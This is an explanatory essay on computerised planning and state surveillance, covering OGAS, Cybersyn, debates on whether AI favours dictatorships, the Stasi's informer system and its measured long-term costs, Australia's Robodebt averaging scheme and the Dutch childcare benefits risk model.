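Soviet officials blocked the network that a computerised plan required, so nobody found out how well such a plan would work. Benjamin Peters tells the story in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer scientist, proposed letting civilian planners use military computers, and lost his post for it. In 1962 Victor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a larger civilian system that became known as OGAS. It was to have one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other major cities, and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, connected by telephone lines. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but the party leadership made him drop that part.

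The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, said he had seen computers in Minsk hen houses that flashed lights and played music to make the hens lay more, and suggested such simple uses instead. According to Peters, he was really worried that the rival Central Statistical Administration would run the network and gain influence over the economy. The Politburo approved computers for individual factories and ministries but not the national network that would have connected them. Many of these systems could not exchange data because each ministry built its own.

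Much of this account of the meeting comes from Glushkov's recollections, and he had reason to blame the ministers, but Peters shows the same rivalry over many years. Factory managers also had little to gain from a system that would reveal their hidden stocks to Moscow, an early case of officials resisting systems that watch them. OGAS shows that "the centre" in the debate between Hayek and Lange was really a group of competing ministries, each of which wanted information about the others and preferred to keep its own to itself. It therefore doesn't settle which of the two economists was right.

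Chile built a much smaller system under its elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. From 1971 the British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team developed Cybersyn, which linked state-run factories to a computer in Santiago by telex. The software checked production figures for unusual changes and alerted the factory first. Higher officials were to be told only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes how the telex network helped the government keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. Beer wanted workers to help design the models of their own factories, but the engineers dealt mostly with managers. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether it would improve production.

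### Scott and the knowledge that plans leave out

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott extends the argument about local knowledge beyond economics. He studies "high modernism", a strong confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. The second did much worse, because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth, fungi and insects that had kept the forest healthy.

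Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge, learned through experience, that such schemes discard. Soviet officials discarded much of it when they forced peasants onto collective farms and gave them sowing instructions from outside. Millions died in the famine of 1932–33, though grain seizures and deliberate repression, not only ignorance of farming, caused many of those deaths. Scott thinks the worst disasters happen when high modernists control an authoritarian state and society is too weak to resist them.

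He also argues that formal plans depend on informal practices they leave out. Soviet factories employed fixers, known as *tolkachi* or "pushers", who travelled the country trading favours and spare materials. Much of this was illegal, but without it many factories could not have met their targets. A computer that enforced the official plan exactly might have made the economy work worse.

Scott chose schemes that failed, which weakens his account. The Soviet economy industrialised quickly and produced huge amounts of steel and weapons, and the economic historian Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that it grew faster than those of most comparable countries until about 1970. Central direction seems to work best when a government wants large amounts of a few things and will accept shortages of everything else. It worked much less well for clothes and shoes, which had to please millions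 of different people.

### Could AI reverse the disadvantage?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari revived the question in a 2018 article, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He argued that democracies did better than dictatorships in the twentieth century largely because they spread information and decisions among many people, while dictatorships tried to process everything in one place. AI can process huge amounts of information centrally, and often improves as it gets more data. For example, a government that forced all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records could have an advantage in medical research over countries that protect privacy. Harari concluded that centralising information, which had been a handicap for dictatorships, might become their main advantage.

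Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig make the case more carefully, in economic terms, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI can turn more local knowledge into data that others can use and process more of it at once, so there is less reason to leave decisions with people on the spot. This weakens part of Hayek's argument. He was thinking of statistics that lumped unlike things together, but a modern system can record each item's place and condition, and a language model can read the foreman's notes. Sensors may also capture some of the steelworker's tacit skill.

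The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde replies in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that better prediction does not solve the problem of incentives. People change their behaviour once they know how a planner will use their data, so past patterns stop holding. Factory A's manager would have as much reason to report 450 blades to an AI as to a clerk. Cameras and meters could detect that lie, but they could not show what a more ambitious manager might have invented, or what customers would have paid for a product nobody has yet made.

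Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace raise a political objection in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Machine learning needs feedback to correct its errors, and authoritarian governments suppress much of it, such as press criticism, open protest and honest reports from officials. A model trained on Ryazan's meat deliveries up to 1959 would probably have forecast another excellent year. Democracies' data are biased too, but their citizens have more ways to point this out. Harari gives this problem more weight in *Nexus* (2024), arguing that dictatorships are bad at correcting their own mistakes and that a dictator who relies on AI may come to depend on a system he cannot control.

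These replies make it doubtful that AI alone would let a dictatorship run an economy better than a democracy with the same technology. They give less reason to doubt that AI could help a dictatorship keep political control, which does not require an efficient economy. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for decades despite chronic shortages, and a secret police force needs far less information to ruin someone's life than a planner needs to run a factory.

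## The Stasi and the human cost of watching a population

The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, watched a country of about 16 million people for almost forty years, and relied mostly on people to do it. Those who worry about dictators using AI often start from this reliance on human labour. Harari, for example, argues in *Nexus* that no earlier secret police could follow everyone, because it never had enough agents, or enough analysts to read their reports. If a shortage of labour protected most citizens, machines that can listen and read would remove that protection. The Stasi is a good test of this argument because it was unusually large for the size of the country and much of its archive survives.

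### Officers, informers and files

East Germany's ruling Socialist Unity Party set up the Stasi in 1950 as its "shield and sword". The Stasi did not foresee an uprising in June 1953, and it expanded for most of the next three decades. According to the BStU, the agency that managed the files after German reunification, it had about 91,000 full-time staff by 1988, and 189,000 informers. Together they made up about one in 60 East Germans. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, a guide from Germany's federal archives, lists motives from political conviction to fear of reprisals, and reports that young recruits often wanted recognition.

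The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk questioned the figure of 189,000 informers in *Stasi konkret* (2013) because it includes people who mainly lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings, and openly loyal citizens whose contact with the Stasi was often much like ordinary official business. In response, BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) examined the files of all 144 such citizens in the county of Nordhausen. Over a third had reported only on matters at work and 13 files contained no reports, but about 30 per cent of the group had also informed on life outside work. The agency decided against removing whole categories from the total, but warned that the Stasi had counted files, many of which lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods.

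Some 12,000 to 13,000 officers handled the informers, or about one officer for every 15 informers. They met each informer in secret and wrote up the conversation. If a report suggested that someone had broken one of the country's political laws, the officer could open an "operational case". The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, explains how Directive 1/76 regulated these cases. Officers made enquiries about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues, tried to place informers close to the suspect, and could ask other departments to open letters or tap the telephone. Then they planned what measures to take. A case might end in prosecution or an attempt to recruit the suspect, or it might be closed if the suspicion came to nothing.

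Surveillance could also end in *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", which meant secretly wrecking someone's life. The Stasi's directive told officers to spread true claims about a person alongside believable false ones, and to organise failures at work and in private life until the person lost confidence. Within opposition groups, officers stirred up envy and suspicion. A senior officer had to approve plans against individuals, and the minister or a deputy had to approve those against organisations or prominent people. The Stasi used these methods mainly when an arrest would have damaged East Germany's reputation abroad. The writer Jürgen Fuchs called them "quiet terror". A campaign could destroy someone's career and friendships without a trial or even an accusation, but it took up a great deal of officers' time.

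### More than the officers could read

The Stasi's own specialists complained for decades about the volume of material, though nobody has measured how much of it went unread. *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* (Booß, 2021) recounts how a new generation of analysts, influenced by cybernetics, hoped that well-organised information would let the ministry steer both itself and the socialist system. Cybernetics, the science of control and feedback, had also inspired Glushkov. One of the analysts' tools was a card with holes along its edges. Clerks cut a hole open to record a trait, such as a trade or a contact in the West. When they pushed a needle through a stack of cards and lifted it, the cards with that trait dropped out.

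The system was often overloaded long before the final crisis. Détente with West Germany in the 1970s brought more visitors, more letters and more applications to travel, and the Stasi wanted to check them all. Booß points out that each extra piece of information can make the important ones harder to find.

Computers helped less than the analysts hoped. *»Big Data« als Vision* (Bergien, 2017) compares the Stasi with the West German federal police and finds that both began to computerise on a large scale in 1969 to cope with a "flood of information". Bergien is sceptical of Booß's earlier suggestion that by 1989 the Stasi was about to create a computerised Orwellian state, because hardly anyone had studied how officers used the machines in practice.

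Machines did not save the Stasi much labour. In the 1970s the department that inspected the post introduced X-ray equipment and devices that opened and resealed envelopes, but people still had to read the letters. The department's staff grew by 41.5 per cent between 1979 and 1983, and in October 1989 it had 2,192 officers.

### What the informers did to trust

Historians have long written that fear of informers poisoned friendships in East Germany. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tried to measure the damage. They could not just compare places with many informers to places with few, because the Stasi did not recruit at random. Across all counties, people who had lived among more informers later expressed slightly more trust in strangers, possibly because the Stasi recruited more heavily where people trusted one another and were better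 able to organise.

The economists therefore used differences between East Germany's 15 districts, each of which was divided into counties. Districts could not make laws and only carried out orders from Berlin, but the Stasi let each of its district offices decide how to do its work. Some offices watched people much more heavily than others. The district of Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 per cent of the population but about a third of the people under constant surveillance. So neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border had the same laws and similar economies, but were watched by different Stasi offices.

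Neighbouring counties can still differ, for example if one has a rebellious pastor who attracts both dissidents and informers. To deal with this, Lichter and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause (here, the number of informers) but has no other route to the outcome (here, trust). Their instrument was the average density of informers in all the *other* counties of the same district. A zealous district chief raises that average, while one county's pastor does not. The calculation has two steps:

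1. predicted density in a county = a + b × (average density in the district's other counties) + controls
2. trust = c + β × (predicted density) + controls

The controls include a separate term for each pair of neighbouring counties, so the estimate of β, the effect of informers on trust, depends only on differences within pairs.

Lichter and colleagues counted only informers who actively spied. These informers made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county during the 1980s. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread between counties, was 0.14 percentage points, or 1.4 informers per thousand residents. They measured outcomes with a survey that had followed East German households since June 1990, and assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

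| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Reciprocal behaviour, a measure of cooperation | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Political interest | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
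| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

The effect on any one person's trust is small. It would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. But the survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved.

Several checks support a causal reading. Within the pairs, the counties that later had more informers did not differ systematically from the others in voter turnout, extremist voting, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s. The results barely change after controlling for political arrests, which suggests that being watched was itself harmful, although the records of those arrests are poor. The timing is also consistent with a causal effect, since political interest was lower immediately after reunification, before citizens gained access to their files in 1992, while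 the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s.

The main weakness is that the instrument cannot rule out other differences between districts. If zealous Stasi chiefs tended to work alongside zealous party officials, effects attributed to informers could have come from the officials instead. Lichter and colleagues controlled for party membership among local elites and their results did not change, but party membership is only a rough measure of zeal. The comparison also covers only 14 districts, and the result for self-employment falls slightly short of statistical significance in two tests designed for small numbers of groups.

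The evidence that Stasi surveillance caused economic damage is stronger than the evidence that it did so by reducing trust. Among people with complete data, controlling for trust and political engagement removes most of the effect on education but only about a quarter of the effect on income. Lichter and colleagues estimate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany, but the estimate extrapolates to a county with no informers, and no such county existed.

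The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), uses the same design and reaches the same conclusions about trust, income, unemployment and self-employment. An earlier version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016), reported that surveillance made more people move away, but the 2019 text finds no significant effect on whether people left their county.

The harm may not carry over fully to electronic surveillance. East Germans had reason to wonder which of their friends was reporting on them, but being watched by a camera does not give people that reason to suspect their friends. Lichter and colleagues expect modern methods to do less damage to trust between people, but think these methods could still damage trust in institutions.

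### Why the Stasi did not save the regime

In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with roughly 2,500 members. Its informers rose to the top of new parties that autumn. Ibrahim Böhme helped found the East German Social Democrats, and Wolfgang Schnur led Democratic Awakening. Yet when the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders on 31 August whether an uprising like that of 1953 was about to break out, a colonel assured him that it was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. Less than six weeks later, about 70,000 people, most of whom belonged to no opposition group, marched through Leipzig.

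The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why such revolutions surprise everyone. People under a dictatorship hide their opinions, and many will protest only once enough others do. In a town of ten people, the first might march alone, the second once one person is marching, the third once two are, and so on, until all ten are on the street. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first marches alone and everyone else stays at home, although opinion in the town is almost the same. To predict a revolution, a secret police force would need to know how many others each person is waiting for, which the person may not know either. Fear of informers makes this harder, because it gives people a reason to hide their opinions.

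Even with perfect knowledge, the government would still have had to decide what to do. Soviet tanks had crushed the uprising of 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks. On 9 October, thousands of police and soldiers stood ready for a protest march in Leipzig. The acting local party chief telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions, got no immediate answer, and let the march go ahead. According to the Bundesarchiv, Mielke was ordering extra protection for the Stasi's offices by late October. On 4 November, state television broadcast a huge demonstration in Berlin live, including criticism of the Stasi. Citizens occupied the Stasi's Erfurt office on 4 December and stormed its headquarters on 15 January 1990.

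### Which limits machines could lift

The Stasi struggled to read letters, listen to calls and search its card indexes largely because it had too few staff for the work. Software can now transcribe speech, summarise letters and compare names across millions of records, at a cost per person watched far below an officer's salary. To this extent the argument about labour is right, and a modern Stasi could watch many more people closely.

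Checking what the software finds is harder to automate. Suppose 2,500 of East Germany's 16 million residents were active opponents of the government, and a program classified 99 per cent of people correctly. It would find about 2,475 of the opponents but also flag about 160,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in 66 would be an opponent. Officers would have to investigate everyone it flagged, unless the government was willing to punish innocent people.

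The Stasi was limited by doctrine as well as labour. It blamed dissent largely on Western subversion, and a program trained on its files would learn to look for the same thing. Booß considers ideological dictatorships especially prone to such distorted perceptions. More analysts or better software also would not have restored Soviet military support or made Krenz willing to order a massacre.

The best reply is that cheap surveillance could make a massacre unnecessary. In the example of the ten citizens, a government that finds and stops the first marcher never faces the other nine. East German police tried something like this in Leipzig in September 1989 by arresting people outside the Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church. The crowds kept growing, but by then thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, and many who stayed could see that the government was losing control.

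## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Under a scheme the press called Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019 after checking almost nothing about them. Stasi officers, by contrast, had to study a person before they could wreck that person's life. Critics of automated government cite Robodebt to argue that automation harms people by removing the official who would have noticed the mistake. They add that this can happen without AI. Robodebt's central operation was division, and it used none of the learned risk scores that Dutch tax officials were using at the time.

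### The old check and its replacement

Australians on benefits declare their earnings each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. Employers report the same wages to the tax office, often only as a total for the year. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures by computer. It found around 300,000 discrepancies a year, and its staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was not, the officer required the employer to state exactly what it had paid. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

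In early 2015 the department proposed to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The proposal was meant to provide most of the A$1.7 billion the government hoped to save over five years through a package of welfare measures, so the department designed it to need as few staff as possible.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explained how the scheme worked in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. A letter told people to go online and explain the difference between the two figures. If they did not answer, could not explain the difference or accepted the tax office's figure, the program spread their pay evenly over the period, recalculated their benefit and raised a debt. Staff were meant to be involved only rarely, much as in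 the Dutch student grants system after 1996.

In September 2016, after pilots and a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had once investigated about that many people in a year.

### How averaging invented debts

Imagine someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefit. The tax office has a total of A$26,000 for the year. Dividing this by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 without any pay. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

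| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | no claim | A$50 |

The program calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department's 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. The person received only A$6,500 in benefits and was entitled to all of it.

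Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount in every fortnight of the period their employer reports. But employers did not have to report income for periods shorter than the tax year, and many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Under the law, income was assessed each fortnight so that people would get help when they had little or no money. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that his reaction to averaging in 2017 was "they can't possibly have done that", but he warned about it that year.

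The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, found that the department's compliance officers had long used income averaging as a last resort before Robodebt, when a thorough search had turned up no better information. Two officials who worked on Robodebt honestly believed they were applying the same principle. But they kept the calculation and dropped the search, so the program averaged the income of anyone who failed to reply.

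### The reversed burden of proof

The department used to look for evidence before it claimed a debt, but under Robodebt people had to disprove the debt. Sometimes it concerned work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for records or reveal that they had been on benefits.

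Many people probably never saw the letter, because the department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped checking. It also left its compliance section's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. According to the Royal Commission, by 27 January 2017 the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system.

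Replying could be as risky as not replying. The website showed people their employer's name and total pay, and many confirmed the total because it was correct. Nobody warned them that the program would then average it, often over the whole year. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either, so people could not find the mistake. Some first heard about their debt from a debt collector. A Senate committee concluded that the department had a conflict of interest, because it recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

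### The warnings

Many officials noticed the error, some before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that reached Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, in February 2015 said the government would need to change the law. That change would have retrospectively altered what people had been entitled to years earlier, and parliament might well have refused it. By early March the version for cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before.

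Staff at Human Services had doubts too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was worried in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other staff told the inquiry that they felt silenced, and some left the public service.

By January 2017 the newspapers were carrying many stories about people with false debts, and the Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead ministers attacked their critics in the media. Social Services got one of its own lawyers to write an opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", which cited no statute or case. The department gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, but withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for any earlier advice,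 officials handed it over and told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax office's figures, although that had always been part of the plan. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics.

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some of its members ruled that an average could not, on its own, prove that a debt existed. Human Services did not appeal against these rulings. It recalculated the winner's debt and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against the government five times, testified that he lost his post afterwards (The New Daily, 2024). In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services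 a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had it finalised.

The department also tried to avoid a court judgment that would have corrected the error for everybody. When Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. Its lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal advice. He answered in September that an average could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the government conceded a second case, Amato, and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

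### Refunds and compensation

In September 2019 the government said it had spent A$606 million on Robodebt and recovered A$785 million. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion, so the scheme lost money even before any compensation.

A class action settlement in 2020 provided about A$112 million, which covered only interest on the money people had wrongly been made to pay. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that about half of the victims would have got less than A$100. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

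In September 2025 the government agreed to a new settlement of A$548.5 million, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* divides it into A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* puts the number of recipients at about 125,000. The claimants' lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

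In 2020 a senator read out letters from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. A few weeks earlier, Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, had denied that the scheme had caused such deaths.

### Who decided?

The economist Dan Davies introduced the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement in which nobody can change a decision or be blamed for it. For example, a stranded airline passenger may face a clerk who can only repeat company policy. The passenger has nobody else to complain to, and the managers who wrote the policy never hear the complaint.

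Robodebt's compliance officers had instructions to send people back to the website. Social Services relied on what Human Services told it about the scheme, and ministers relied on both departments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a cabinet proposal as a "warranty" from the head of a department that it has identified and explained all the issues. Robodebt was in one of 51 proposals in a single budget submission. The cabinet committee that approved it met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from summaries. Ministers later defended the scheme by pointing to the Ombudsman, who had relied on the departments' assurances.

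Still, individuals made choices, and some of them hid what they knew. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. That October, its inspector found that "apprehended bias" had affected the decision, as ACOSS (2024), the national council of welfare organisations, noted. The anti-corruption commission began investigating in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services deliberately misled Social Services in 2015 by saying that the scheme would not use averaging, and Serena Wilson of Social Services misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison and three other officials. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it are inadmissible in a criminal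 trial. According to Canberra Daily, all the other investigations that the Royal Commission recommended are also complete.

The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he knew the departments had asked for a change in the law, so he should have asked why they no longer wanted one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission answered that departments often settled such differences while developing a proposal. It added that if he had asked, Social Services would probably have assured him that it now understood the scheme better. This supports Davies's account, because even a minister who asked the right question might have got a wrong answer. But the anti-corruption commission was judging Morrison's personal honesty, and an honest minister can still be responsible for failing to find out what his department is doing.

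### Ministers or the machine

Some would reply that ministers and senior officials caused all this and that the computer was only a tool that did what they wanted. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and managers pressed their staff to deliver the savings on an unrealistic timetable.

The 2015 trials also support this reply. Staff handled those cases by hand but still relied on the tax office's figures to raise debts when people did not respond. Involving an official therefore did not protect people once the department had told its officials to accept the average. After the online system failed, the department also had to bring in many temporary workers, and averaging continued until late 2019.

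The speed of automation helps explain the scheme's first few months. By early January 2017 the department had sent out 169,000 debt notices, and most of the public had only just heard of the scheme. But the government then had almost three years in which it could have stopped, so speed cannot explain why the scheme lasted so long either.

The harm required both the computer program and officials who were willing to ignore the law. With the old check, the same ministers could have pursued about 20,000 people a year, and an officer would have asked employers for details before claiming any money. Paying enough officers to check 866,857 cases this way would have used up much of the expected savings. Automation made it cheap to accuse people without evidence, and the plan would have had little appeal to a government looking for savings without it.

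The Royal Commission recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the anti-corruption commission reports that the government has done this. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms, a clear route to review and a body to audit the systems. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 such rules were still the subject of a private member's bill, which would require transparency, human oversight and review rights. Human oversight would have helped people in 2015 only if the overseer had been required to contact their employers.

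## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's fraud model, unlike Robodebt's formula, was trained on past cases. Officials reviewed each childcare benefits application the model selected, but nobody told them why it had been selected. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they had mostly been entitled to, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Critics of algocracy often cite the scandal as proof that opaque algorithms make public decisions impossible to challenge.

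### Danaher's argument

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), separates two worries about government by algorithm. One is that agencies collect and use people's data covertly, which is a problem of privacy. The other is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision. He thinks opacity is at least as serious, and his argument about it has two premises and a conclusion:

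1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise assumes that a procedure's legitimacy depends on both its results and how it treats people. On this view, a court may not mistreat witnesses just to make its verdicts more accurate, and respectful treatment does not make a procedure legitimate if it plainly leads to bad decisions. Danaher adapts the argument from David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if experts decide better than everyone else, they may be unable to justify their decisions in terms other people can understand.

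To support his second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses in which a program puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know this saves room, but they cannot find anything without the program's directions. He fears that public decision-making will gradually come to work like these warehouses as convenient systems accumulate.

One objection is that a rough understanding should be enough, so taxpayers may only need to know that a program looks for likely tax evaders. Danaher replies that people the state coerces must be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, though not every line of code. Another objection is that governments could use programs that people can understand. Danaher accepts this in principle but sees three obstacles: agencies and companies keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret,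 and each program interacts with many others. A critic might also say that the real threat comes from the people who design the systems. Danaher answers that the public has then exchanged rule by algorithm for rule by experts, which has the same defect.

Danaher considers both resisting algocracy and accommodating it. He doubts that resistance is practical or even desirable, because algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities from officials' prejudices, although Danaher notes that programmers can build the same prejudices into the software.

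Accommodation means keeping the algorithms while preserving people's ability to take part. Danaher examines four ways to do this:

- Officials or courts could review the algorithms, but they would need experts to explain them.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's reasoning, though probably not enough to follow a program that compares billions of records.
- Citizens could record officials in turn, but a recording does not explain a calculation.
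- Each citizen could have an AI assistant, but might end up deferring to the assistant instead.

He concludes that some combination of review and enhancement is the best hope, but he is not optimistic about it. AI assistants have since become widely available, which makes the last option more realistic than it was in 2016. An assistant can explain a confusing letter from the tax office, but not a risk score that the office refuses to disclose.

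The hardest objection for Danaher is that few citizens understood how government worked even before it used computers. He calls this a compromise worth improving on, and fears that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. If so, opacity is a matter of degree, and critics of algorithms have to show that algorithms made government more opaque in a particular case. In a later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, he argues that algorithmic government can free people as well as enslave them.

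### What the model did

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96 per cent of a family's childcare costs, and the poorest parents get the highest share. Around 583,000 households receive it. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the final amount later.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the department's risk model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2020). The department had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Every month the model added up the points for each application and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications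 by hand, and the rest went through automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The department's director said not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough to produce a high score without other indicators. The model treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so the common claim that it singled out dual nationals is mistaken. The department removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown it no longer helped predict errors.

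The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners' right to the benefit depends on whether they live in the Netherlands lawfully, which the model did not consider. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) issued a further decision that November, and Computable reports that it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further and calls the model racial profiling. The government replied to Amnesty that asking whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor, but this is hard to accept because the answer changed the person's score.

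A model can learn such a pattern even if it is false. Suppose foreigners and Dutch citizens both make errors in 10 per cent of their applications, but officials have checked 40 per cent of the foreigners' applications and 10 per cent of the Dutch citizens'. They will have found errors in 4 per cent of the foreigners' applications and 1 per cent of the others. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, the model will estimate that foreigners are four times as likely to make errors. Neither investigation established that this happened in the Netherlands, but officials did check some nationalities more closely. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, whom they found by searching a database, without using the model.

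The official who received a high-scoring application could see that the model had selected it, but not which indicators had raised its score. The official reviewed the application and often asked the parent for documents, and the department could withhold payment in the meantime. Amnesty International describes the model as a black box for this reason. However, a scorecard that adds up points is one of the easier kinds of model to interpret, and the data protection authority's investigators could read which indicators it used. The department could have shown its officials the same scorecard. The Dutch case therefore mainly illustrates secrecy, one of Danaher's three obstacles. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and it did not correct this until April 2019.

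### All or nothing

The worst damage came from how officials responded to errors. If a parent had left out a signature or paid slightly too little of their share of the childcare costs, the department cancelled the benefit for the whole year and demanded all of it back.

Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 96 per cent, or €11,520, and the parents owe the remaining €480 but pay only €280. If the department reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid, it would reclaim €192. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €11,520, although the money had already gone to the childcare centre. A rich family that received a third of the same costs would have had to repay €4,000 for the same mistake.

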